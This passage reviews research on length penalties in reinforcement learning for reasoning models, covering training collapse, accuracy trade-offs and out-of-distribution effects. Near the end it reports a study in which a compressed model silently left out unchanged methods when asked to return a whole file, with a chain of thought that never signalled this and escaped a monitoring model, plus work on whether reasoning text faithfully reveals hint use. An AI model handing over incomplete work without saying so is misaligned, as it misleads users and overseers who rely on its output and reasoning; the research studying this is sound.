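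They first found that the limit made the advantages noisier. Before any training, the average spread of advantages within a question was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Under GRPO, if only one of 16 rollouts gives a correct answer within the limit, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 and that rollout's advantage is 3.9. If eight succeed, each has an advantage of 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone success most strongly, even though it may have been luck, and a tight limit produces many lone successes early in training.

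Their remedy is to subtract the group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The lone success then gets about 1.9 times the advantage that each success gets in a group with eight. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with the batch-wise version it began to recover after about 100 steps and was about 3 points higher at a similar length. Liu, Dong and colleagues also offer a proof that more variable rewards make the advantages more biased. Its last step conflicts with their own formula, in which the relevant factor shrinks as the variance grows, so the training curves are better evidence. Batch-wise division should also largely fix the problem Arora and Zanette found, because right and wrong answers elsewhere in the batch keep the standard deviation large.

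Accuracy still did not recover fully, and the entropy of the model's token probabilities was falling towards zero. This fall, called entropy collapse, means the model has nearly stopped trying alternatives. Liu, Dong and colleagues traced it to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO. Once an update has raised a token's probability by more than a set factor, usually 1.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token at 1% reaches that cap at 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. The cap therefore limits unlikely tokens almost exclusively.

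Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but many of them were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the cap to 1.28 while leaving the lower bound at 0.8 let these words keep contributing to training. Entropy then dipped and rose again. These words also make outputs longer, so the change partly counteracts the penalty. The entropy result doesn't show whether a model with lower entropy can solve fewer problems.

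The last problem was that many questions had no effect on the training updates because all 16 of their rollouts received the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 scored zero for nearly half the questions, mostly because every rollout ran past the limit. Later, all 16 were correct for nearly 40% of the questions in a batch. The updates therefore depended on a shrinking and unrepresentative set of questions. Rollout length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

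Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this plateau to overfitting to easy questions. The effect must be indirect, because under this rule an all-correct group has no advantages and so can't reward short answers. They removed the plateau by discarding every question whose rollouts all scored the same and sampling new questions until the batch was full. Outputs then shortened quickly at first and later grew again, using more of the allowed length.

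With all three changes, the 7B model's average output over five maths benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose slightly on all five, for example from 93.6% to 94.2% on MATH and from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. The 1.5B model's average output fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its accuracy also rose on every benchmark.

### Penalties on wrong answers

Some rules also penalise wrong answers for being long. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that this destabilises training under GRPO.

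Suppose a group has only two rollouts, both wrong, and the reward falls slightly with length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter one an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, however small the difference in length. The penalty's strength cancels, as in the all-correct case, so even a tiny penalty trains the model to stop early. The advantages stay bounded when the lengths become similar, and in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9. Lee and colleagues describe them as growing to infinity, but their own calculation gives 1 for two rollouts. The danger is that the pressure to shorten outputs never fades as they get shorter.

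How often every attempt in a group fails depends on the difficulty of the question. A model that solves a question 20% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 2.8% of groups, while one that solves it 5% of the time will do so in 44%. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a penalty on wrong answers has a much weaker effect, but it acts at every step.

Lee and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers. They varied only the strength of the length term on wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and average number of tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

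| Step | No term on wrong answers, first run | No term on wrong answers, second run | Strength 0.01 on wrong answers | Strength 0.10 on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a term on wrong answers collapsed, including one at 0.05. One of the two runs without the term also collapsed, declining at almost the same pace as the run at 0.01. If runs without the term collapse half the time, three out of three would collapse by chance one time in eight. The printed formula gives short wrong answers the lowest scores, but the explanation depends on long ones scoring lowest. If the runs used the printed formula, the explanation can't be right for them.

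Their other comparisons give mixed evidence. A plain penalty on every answer, which clearly lowers the score of long wrong ones, ended at 68.0% and 561 tokens. But a rule with no length term on wrong answers also failed, ending at 55.8%. It was based on *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), which scores every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. That paper introduced the −1 because a length reward sped up a decline in the number of questions the model got right in every sample. Penalising the length of wrong answers is probably harmful under GRPO, but training can also collapse without it.

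Lee and colleagues argue that training without a term on wrong answers fails because it shortens the correct ones too much. In an all-correct group, the shortest rollout earns a full-sized advantage however short the answers already are, which matches Arora and Zanette's result. An early warning sign was the share of groups with identical rewards. In runs that later collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, whereas in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

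The ACOER method rewards brevity only in correct answers. It measures length against a budget equal to 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. It raises the penalty strength by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over 100 steps. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than at the start. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training on correctness alone cut the length to 4,091 tokens by step 1,000, so ACOER's answers were about 48% shorter than that run's.

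ACOER stayed stable in its single run, but so did one of the two runs with a fixed bonus, so this result is little evidence of how reliably ACOER prevents collapse. Lowering the adjustable strength also has no effect in all-correct groups, where Lee and colleagues locate the danger, because the strength cancels out there.

### Penalties that start too early

The Kimi Team first trained their model without a length penalty and added one later, because an early penalty hindered training. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tested a penalty applied from the first step. They changed only the reward in several published training recipes. The table gives average accuracy and response length at the end of training for a logic-puzzle recipe, which starts from a base model not trained in reasoning, and for DeepScaleR, an open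 maths recipe.

| Reward from the first step | Logic puzzles | Maths (DeepScaleR) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens |
| Position in the group (Kimi Team and colleagues) | 9%, 33 tokens | 0%, 9 tokens |
| Sigmoid (Arora and Zanette) | 68%, 843 tokens | 35.5%, 1,537 tokens |
| Hard limit (Hou and colleagues) | 76%, 793 tokens | 45.8%, 1,621 tokens |
| Short-RL (Yuan and colleagues) | 93%, 535 tokens | 48.0%, 1,700 tokens |

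An answer of nine tokens contains no reasoning. Under the Kimi rule, outputs collapsed early in training. Yuan and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1 on the logic puzzles, and none prevented the collapse. Timing may not be the only cause, because Kimi's is the only one of the four penalties in the table that lowers the score of a wrong answer for being long, and a model that solves few questions produces mostly wrong answers. But the sigmoid rule doesn't penalise wrong answers for length, and it still lost about 11 points on both tasks, so starting the penalty early seems to be harmful in itself.

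Yuan and colleagues' method, Short-RL, changes the Kimi rule in three ways. It applies the length term only to correct answers. It treats all correct answers alike if their length is within a set tolerance of the shortest one (200 tokens for the logic puzzles). It also switches the length term off whenever accuracy in the current batch is too far below the best so far (more than 5 points in the logic runs). A penalty that is switched off in this way is known as a lazy penalty. With only the first two changes, outputs stayed diverse but accuracy was unstable in some runs.

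A toy problem makes it easier to see why a model needs to be able to solve the task first. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers to multiply a string of numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples gave the running product after every number, and the others gave only the final result. The models quickly learned to answer correctly when they wrote out the working, but when they gave only the result they were guessing and were right half the time.

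This difference alone makes outputs longer during reinforcement learning. If a share $p$ of a model's outputs include the working, and training keeps only the correct outputs, the share in the next round is $2p/(1+p)$. A share that starts at 10% rises to 18%, then 31%, then 47% over three rounds.

A length penalty instead favours shorter responses, and Tsilivis and colleagues studied when training with one succeeds. They used strings of 15 numbers and added a third kind of example, with about half the working. In the training data, 10% of examples had the full working, 10% had the partial working and the rest had none. During pre-training, accuracy under random sampling jumped from 50% to about 55% when the model learned the full working, and later to about 60% when it learned the partial working. They then started reinforcement learning from different pre-training checkpoints, with and without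 a length penalty. Whether the penalised runs succeeded depended on which of these jumps the model had already made.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the penalty subtracts $\alpha$ from the score for each token. The full working takes 15 tokens and is always right, so it scores $1-15\alpha$. A guess takes one token and scores $\tfrac{1}{2}-\alpha$ on average, which is higher if $\alpha$ is above 0.036. The partial working takes eight tokens and scores $1-8\alpha$, which is higher than the average for a guess if $\alpha$ is below 0.071. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a model that has learned only the full working does best by guessing, while one that has also learned the partial working does best by using it. The same penalty can therefore lead to either guessing or concise reasoning, depending on when in training the penalty starts.

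Waiting also matters when there is no penalty. In their main experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a penalty could fail if it began too early, even though outputs grew longer.

### Is the optimiser to blame, or the penalty?

The best support for the DLER claim comes from an experiment that kept the improved training and changed the penalty. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared their hard limit with three more elaborate rules, including the maximum-length version of L1. None gave a better combination of accuracy and length than the others, and they differed only in whether they moved the model towards shorter outputs or higher accuracy. One of the rules, Laser, also did better with the improved training than in the models its developers had released, with similar or shorter outputs. Arora and Zanette's ablation also supports the claim, because accuracy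 fell when they kept the reward fixed and changed only how the advantages were computed.

In other experiments, which kept the optimiser fixed, the penalty had a large effect. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward for answers that were correct but too long. With a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer, a 1.5B model fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500. With a reward of 0.5, it scored 28.8% and 82.2%. DLER also gives overlong correct answers 0, but its 1.5B model reached 34.4% on AIME 2024, so a reward of 0 does not always make training fail. The two results are compatible if good optimisation widens the range of penalties that work, while under weaker optimisation the choice of penalty can determine whether training fails.

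The hard limit is also a less neutral test than its simplicity suggests. When every answer in a group is wrong, or every answer is correct and within the limit, all the advantages are zero, so the pressures that Arora and Zanette describe, and those that Lee and colleagues describe, never arise in that group. A per-token penalty or the Kimi rule would have been a harder test of the claim that the penalty hardly matters, but neither was among the four rules compared.

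The recipe also did not prevent every loss of accuracy. On a stronger 8B model, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to public training data that was too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by applying only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, scaled by 0.7, and outputs were still 46% shorter. For the 7B model, accuracy from a single attempt was unchanged, but with 16 attempts per question the original solved 83.3% of AIME 2024 and the DLER model 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to catch up, though it produced them in less than half the time.

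All these comparisons are with the model before training, not with the same recipe run without a limit. Without the limit, the recipe might have raised accuracy further, so the penalty could have reduced accuracy even where it was equal before and after training.

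## Accuracy on the training tasks and on unfamiliar ones

In theory, a length penalty need not reduce accuracy. Arora and Zanette proved this for the model that maximizes their expected reward. Wrong responses score zero and correct ones always score more, so moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one always raises the expected reward. The proof holds for any penalty strength below 1, so developers can't use it to explain why accuracy falls when they raise the strength, or to choose a strength.

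### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that training can give the model any distribution over responses, separately for each prompt. If the penalty rises with length, the best such model would put all its probability on the shortest correct response, which is the bare answer with no working. It would not need the working because, under this assumption, training can give it every answer in advance.

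Arora and Zanette justify the assumption by citing the expressive power of neural networks. A large enough network could memorise the answers to a fixed list of questions, but a model has to work out the answer to a new question, and it does much of that work in the tokens that the penalty discourages.

The proof also assumes that every prompt has at least one correct response. That is true of any question with an answer, but training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Arora and Zanette sampled eight rollouts per problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight in 66% of groups and learn nothing from those groups.

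A real model also can't set its behaviour on each question independently, because the same weights produce every response. Suppose a model can write in a brief or a thorough style but can't tell easy questions from hard ones, so it must use one style for all of them. A fifth of the questions are hard. The model always answers the easy questions correctly in either style, but it answers 60% of the hard ones correctly in the thorough style and 30% in the brief style. Its overall accuracy is then 92% in the thorough style and 86% in the brief one.

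If the penalty subtracts $\delta$ more from a thorough correct answer than from a brief one, the thorough style earns an average reward of $0.92(1-\delta)$ and the brief style earns $0.86$. The brief style earns more once $\delta$ exceeds 0.065, and the model then loses 6 percentage points of accuracy, even though every correct answer still scores above every wrong one. A model that could distinguish hard questions from easy ones would keep the thorough style on the hard ones until $\delta$ reached 0.5.

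In a short training run, chance can also favour a worse method. Suppose four of eight rollouts use a shortcut that is right 60% of the time, and the other four use a full solution that is right 90% of the time. In about 27% of such groups, the shortcut produces at least as many correct answers as the full solution, so any length penalty gives it more reward. These errors average out over many groups, but in Arora and Zanette's short run, the models saw each training problem only about once.

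### The cost on mathematics benchmarks

Arora and Zanette experimented with two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The training problems came from school and competition maths and had numerical answers. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, as well as on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for the 7B model.

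| Penalty strength | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

Arora and Zanette highlight one model that used 30% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost about 1 point of accuracy, and another that used 30% fewer on AIME and lost about 2 points. The first, trained with a length penalty of 0.1, used only 17% fewer tokens on AIME and lost 4 points there. The second had a penalty of 0.2 and lost 5 points on MATH-500.

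The AIME figures are too noisy to rank the settings. The exam has 30 questions, and with ten samples of each, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 3 points. The 10-point drops in accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 at the highest strength are much too large to be noise.

Training alone accounts for part of the reduction in output length. With the penalty strength set to zero, it cut MATH-500 outputs by 704 tokens, which is 58% of the reduction at a strength of 0.1. Compared with that unpenalised run, the run at 0.1 produced outputs 15% shorter and was 0.6 percentage points less accurate.

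Whether a length penalty appears to raise or lower accuracy can depend on which model is used for comparison. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 76.3% with 676 tokens before training. Training without a penalty raised this to 85.8% with 1,283 tokens, while training with the penalty set to 0.2 gave 79.5% with 296 tokens. The penalised model therefore scored 3.2 points higher than the original model but 6.3 points lower than the model trained without a penalty.

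The strongest penalty hurt accuracy more on elementary-school problems than on AIME. On GSM8K, the 7B model's responses shrank from 1,626 tokens to 106, which leaves little room to work through a problem with several steps. A likely reason is that the model almost always solves such problems, so its rollouts differ mainly in length and the penalty supplies most of the training signal.

Penalised training still did better than simpler ways of saving tokens. When Arora and Zanette cut off the original 7B model at 12,000 tokens, it scored 48.0% on AIME with an average of 8,911 tokens, compared with 53.3% at 9,209 for the model trained with a penalty of 0.2. When they instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the shortest correct solution among eight samples, it scored only 20.0% on AIME and 78.2% on MATH-500. Imitation trains the model on short correct solutions even when they reached the answer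 by luck, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the shortened model and lowers the probability of short attempts that fail.

Some models can shorten their outputs more than others without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues used LEASH, which adjusts the penalty strength to reach a target average length, and tested the trained models on four maths competitions. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the 1.5B DeepSeek model's outputs became 63% shorter and its average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much stronger model, started at 75.5% accuracy. With a target of 8,000 tokens, it lost 5.5 percentage points, and its outputs became only 38% shorter.

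The stronger model's outputs were initially longer (19,553 tokens against 15,727), so length alone is a poor guide to how much of an output is unnecessary. The DLER recipe produced a similar pattern, in which two weaker models kept their accuracy but a stronger one became less accurate at first.

Li and colleagues compared LEASH with a constant penalty at the same targets, but not with unpenalised training. On the 1.5B model, LEASH scored 2.4 points higher than the constant penalty and gave shorter outputs. On the 4B model with the tighter target, the difference was 0.2 points.

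They also retested L1-Max, the version of L1 that treats the length in the prompt as a maximum. It averaged 32.0% with only 2,893 tokens, 1.1 points below the original DeepSeek model. It gained 4.9 points on AMC, the easiest of the four competitions, but lost about 3 points on each of the others. The 1.1-point gap probably also understates the accuracy lost to length training, because Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR, a version of the DeepSeek model with further maths training.

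### How the savings divide between easy and hard problems

Ideally, a length penalty would shorten responses most on questions that need little reasoning, and the sigmoid reward already does this. At a penalty strength of 0.2, Arora and Zanette's 7B model used 82% fewer tokens than the unpenalised run on GSM8K, 41% fewer on MATH-500 and 21% fewer on AIME.

Xiang and colleagues designed their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) to widen the gap in token use between hard and easy questions. It penalises length less on questions the model rarely solves. They applied it to DeepScaleR-1.5B, then pooled the questions from three maths benchmarks and ranked them by how often each model solved them. The ALP model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original DeepScaleR and 1.36 times for L1-Max. The ALP model used only 21% of its tokens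 on the easiest half of the questions.

A 1.5B model that Arora and Zanette trained at 0.2 reached a ratio of 4.57, although their reward has no term for difficulty. Ling and colleagues objected that such a reward puts the same pressure on every question. Even if it does, a model can shorten some answers more than others, because on hard questions shortening soon leads to wrong answers. The compared models had different starting points and training data, so the gap between 4.57 and 5.35 is not good evidence for either rule.

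Xiang and colleagues stopped every output at 4,096 tokens in these tests, which makes the accuracy results hard to interpret. ALP shortened outputs by 72% on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 81% to 80%, and by 42% on AIME, where it rose from 22% to 24%. But DeepScaleR had averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off most of its attempts.

Under the same limit, the 1.5B DeepSeek model scored 12% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams combined, and ALP raised this to 25%. Li and colleagues allowed the same model up to 32,768 tokens and measured 31.4% and 23.1% on the two exams before any penalty. Most of the apparent gain from ALP therefore probably came from finishing within the limit.

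ALP was less selective about what it cut from each response than Xiang and colleagues suggest. They counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning. Planning words such as "first" and "next" fell to 45% of their earlier count, about the same as repeated phrases (47%) and the length of the whole response (49%), although Xiang and colleagues describe planning as relatively preserved. Words for checking and backtracking, the steps that catch mistakes in a first attempt, fell further, to 34% and 38%.

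Apriel-Reasoner tests the same idea on a larger model. Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15B model on maths, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and calls to external functions, using their penalty scaled by solve rate. Outputs became 32% shorter on AIME 2025 and about 50% shorter on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

In a second run, the penalty ignored difficulty. The model trained with this fixed penalty used almost as many tokens on AIME as the one trained with the scaled penalty (11,100 and 11,300), but it scored 71.7% compared with 78.3%. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 67.7% compared with 70.8%. The original model had scored 73.3% on AIME and 61.4% on LiveCodeBench. Pardinas and colleagues did not run the training without a penalty, so it is unknown how much either penalty lowered accuracy.

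They also grouped the AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. In the hardest group, the model trained with the scaled penalty wrote more, and its accuracy was 22%, compared with 10% for the fixed-penalty model. In the easiest group, its correct answers were 6% shorter. This is the intended pattern, but the grouping exaggerates it. The hardest group includes problems that the fixed-penalty model failed partly by bad luck, and any other model would tend to do better on those.

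Pardinas and colleagues split the AIME outputs into reasoning steps and found about as many steps as before training, but correct responses used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step. Cutting words within steps should be safer than cutting whole steps, which may help explain why accuracy held up.

### When a penalty raises accuracy

A penalised model can also be more accurate than one trained the same way without the penalty. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on three small models, using a mild penalty per token. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500.

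| Model | Before training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.4%, 1,977 | 68.2%, 686 | 71.4%, 496 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2%, 1,109 | 70.0%, 672 | 71.2%, 405 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6%, 5,770 | 77.2%, 1,929 | 80.4%, 1,105 |

Each gain is small enough to be chance on 500 questions, though all three are in the same direction.

One possible explanation is that small reasoning models often fail to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong answers were longer than right ones, and that many repeated the same sentences over and over. In a 1.5B model fine-tuned on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, more than 60% of the wrong answers were such loops. One output contained the word "wait" 577 times and reached the length limit without an answer.

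The end token was among the five most likely next tokens in 87.5% of the loops checked. Raising its probability during sampling, without any training, cut the 1.5B DeepSeek model's average output from 5,870 tokens to 2,616, while accuracy went from 80.6% to 81.1%. More than half of the model's text could therefore be removed without changing how it reasons. A length penalty can achieve the same reduction and also let the model reach some answers it would otherwise never have reached.

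In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), a length penalty raised accuracy on a reading task, and loops can't explain the gain. In the task, Flawed Fictions, the model reads a story of about 900 tokens and decides whether it has a plot hole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 57%, barely better than guessing. After reinforcement learning it scored 88.7% with an average of 115 tokens. With a length penalty added, accuracy rose to 91.9% and the average output fell to 17 tokens.

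The LiteReason paper then added the penalty to its own method, which replaces some sentences of reasoning with vectors the model computes and feeds back into itself. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.5%, and the written output fell from 34 tokens to 6.

The test set has only about 62 stories, 15% of a collection of 414, so the first gain of 3.2 points amounts to two stories. The reported standard errors are well under 1 point, but they appear to reflect repeated runs on the same stories, so they are little help in predicting how the model would do on new ones.

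Even if the gain is due to chance, the model lost no accuracy by dropping nearly all its written reasoning. Seventeen tokens are too few to write out a comparison of the events in a story, so the model presumably compares them while processing the story and writes only the answer. Very short responses may also have helped training, because a larger share of the tokens credited for a correct answer are relevant to it.

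A model might also learn to spot traces of editing without following the plot, because an algorithm that uses language models inserted the plot holes into existing stories. This shortcut would need few words and would fail on stories with natural mistakes.

### Tasks absent from the training

An out-of-distribution task is of a kind that did not appear in the training with the penalty. Length and accuracy on such tasks are separate questions, since a penalised model might stay brief and still answer correctly, stay brief and make more mistakes, or return to its old length.

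Li and colleagues claim in the LEASH paper's abstract that their method shortens outputs on coding and instruction following, but they report no results for either. Their unfamiliar benchmarks are GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Pardinas and colleagues used the same two, and neither was among their five training domains. They also trained a version on maths and code only. The table shows accuracy and average tokens, with the token counts for the 15B model rounded to the nearest hundred.

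| Model and training | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 17.2%, 10,943 | 18.9%, 6,099 |
| 1.5B, LEASH, target 4,000 | 22.7%, 3,908 | 19.7%, 2,222 |
| 4B, before | 65.8%, 9,082 | 74.0%, 4,742 |
| 4B, LEASH, target 12,000 | 66.7%, 7,182 | 74.1%, 3,900 |
| 4B, LEASH, target 8,000 | 64.6%, 6,302 | 73.9%, 3,406 |
| 15B, before | 68.8%, 10,500 | 76.4%, 3,500 |
| 15B, fixed penalty | 68.9%, 4,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 |
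| 15B, penalty scaled by solve rate | 69.8%, 5,800 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| 15B, scaled penalty, maths and code only | 69.1%, 6,200 | 75.9%, 1,900 |

Outputs were also shorter on the unfamiliar benchmarks in every case. The 1.5B model's outputs became 64% shorter, about the same as on maths. The 4B model's outputs shortened somewhat less than on maths, by 20% and 30% compared with 26% and 38%.

The 4B model seems to have learned to write less in general, rather than to stay under a limit. The strongest evidence is its results on MMLU-Pro, where the original model averaged 4,742 tokens, already far below either target. LEASH gives no bonus for being further under the target, yet training still shortened outputs by 18% and 28%.

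Gurung and colleagues saw a weaker version of this without a length penalty. Models trained with LiteReason on stories kept the original model's abilities and also wrote less on maths and general-knowledge questions, though the reduction was smaller than on stories.

Accuracy also stayed mostly the same. Apart from the 1.5B model's gain on GPQA, no score in the table changed by more than 1.2 points. The version of the 15B model trained only on maths and code is especially informative because its training was furthest from the test material. It used about 40% fewer tokens on GPQA and 46% fewer on MMLU-Pro, and its accuracy changed by +0.3 and −0.5 points, respectively.

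The exception is probably an artefact. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the 1.5B model started at 17.2%. Zhang and colleagues measured 40.4% for the same model. In the LEASH tests, the original model was presumably running out of tokens or giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Shorter outputs could fix either problem without any improvement in reasoning.

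These results also lack an unpenalised run for comparison, so an unchanged score could still be lower than it would have been without the penalty. The models are small by current standards. The largest, Apriel-Reasoner, has 15 billion parameters, and most of the others have 7 billion or fewer and were trained only on mathematics. Small distilled models that loop until they hit a limit produce a lot of text that can be cut, and a large model that already stops at a sensible point may produce much less.

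GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also lenient tests, because they need fewer tokens than the training problems. With the 8,000-token target, the 4B model lost 5.5 points on competition maths, where it had averaged 19,553 tokens, but only 0.6 on the two unfamiliar benchmarks, where it had averaged 6,912. A general habit of brevity would do more harm on an unfamiliar task that needs more reasoning than the training problems, such as a long job with many tool calls. Li and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks and tool use to future work. Gurung and colleagues had a longer task, planning the next chapter of a book from about 6,500 tokens of material, but did not use the length penalty there because they expected it to be hard to balance.

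## Shortcuts, refusals and what the reasoning text reveals

A multiple-choice benchmark measures whether a model picks the right option, but not whether it would finish a tedious job, how it refuses a request, or whether its chain of thought reveals why it chose an answer. Training on maths problems gives no direct feedback on these behaviours either, so a length penalty could change them without anyone noticing.

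In early 2026, two researchers spent about two weeks looking for such side effects. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 of the maths problems released by Arora and Zanette, using the same sigmoid rule, which penalises length only in correct answers. They also trained Nemotron-Nano-8B, and for some tests they used the 7B models that Arora and Zanette had already trained. Their most compressed model wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original Qwen3-4B. They also did runs with no length penalty to separate some effects of the penalty from those of maths training in general.

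Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but each checkpoint attempted each of the exam's 30 problems only once. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 9 points, which is too large to reliably detect anything smaller than a collapse in accuracy.

### Jobs left half done

The first test asked the model to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelling, "independant". The original Qwen3-4B recited the text, checked each word, and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps at a penalty strength of 0.4, the model was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it judged the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

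With 100 samples per model, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 50. The gap also comes from a single text. The comparison is with the model before training, so maths training without a penalty might have caused some of the difference.

The model chose the paragraph method at the start of its chain of thought, and this timing is more informative than the size of the drop. Because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, discouraging a long rollout also makes the model less likely to write the sentence stating its plan. The model could still check word by word, and did so when told to work step by step.

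The second test used code-refactoring tasks. The model receives the code for a class and must turn one of its methods into a standalone function, then return the complete edited code. The researchers took 50 samples per task from the original model, a model trained without a penalty, and their most compressed model, which was trained for 100 steps at a penalty strength of 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6.

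The compressed model's accuracy fell sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method used to be. None of the methods it left out needed editing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need a change, the model wrote the class out to the end and its accuracy recovered fully.

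They conclude that the model still does the essential part of the task and skips only the copying. That reading is generous, because the user asked for the whole file and will lose working code if they paste the output over the old one. Still, the omission suggests that the model can distinguish necessary edits from repetition, which is better than stopping at a random point.

The penalty in these runs covered the final answer as well as the chain of thought. Shortening the answer to a maths problem loses little because it is already short, but in refactoring the answer is the code the user asked for. A developer who wants shorter reasoning could penalise only the tokens before the answer, though this experiment didn't test whether that prevents the omissions.

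The researchers also gave the chains of thought to another language model and asked it to identify which outputs would leave methods out, but it couldn't. The compressed model never wrote that it was going to stop early.

### Shorter refusals

The researchers sent the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, and a judge model classified each reply as full compliance, compliance with caveats, a soft refusal that gives reasons, or a hard refusal that is terse and strict. They expected full compliance and hard refusals to become more common, because both are simpler to write than a qualified reply.

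The reported significance figures imply that hard refusals rose by about 5 percentage points on Qwen3-4B, 8 on the distilled 7B model and 3 on Nemotron-Nano-8B, compared with the same training at a penalty strength of zero. Soft refusals fell. The two kinds of compliance changed little, and the direction of change varied between models.

These increases are between 2.4 and 7.1 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be noise from sampling replies. The standard errors don't include variance between training runs, so another run might have shifted refusals by a few points either way. But refusals increased in three models from different sources, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

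The penalty therefore seems to have made refusals blunter without much changing how willing the models are to help with fraud. This mainly hurts people with an innocent reason for asking, who no longer learn why the model refused.

Ordinary conversation showed no clear change. The researchers took 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real user chats, and had a judge compare answers from Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty at 0.4 and at zero. The judge looked for confident false claims, confused or contradictory answers, a hostile or crude tone, and too much or too little information. The results were very similar, but 100 requests are too few to reveal a change of a few points, and the judge saw only the final answers.

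### Two ways to count an acknowledged hint

Shorter reasoning can be just as informative. Arora and Zanette asked the original 7B model how much 1 + 1 is, and it wrote more than a page about apples, fingers, number lines, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. The model they trained at a penalty strength of 0.4 wrote three sentences. The page reveals no more about how the model arrived at 2 than the three sentences do, since the model had presumably computed the answer before it wrote the explanation.

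Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answers. Researchers can't observe those causes directly, so they often add a known one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should reflect that.

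In a later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette ran this test and reported that length penalties reduce faithfulness. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained a keyword such as "Stanford" or "professor". The other two researchers tested the same trained models but used a judge model, which counted a chain as faithful only if it said that the answer depended on the hint. On this measure, faithfulness rose with penalty strength for every type of hint they tried.

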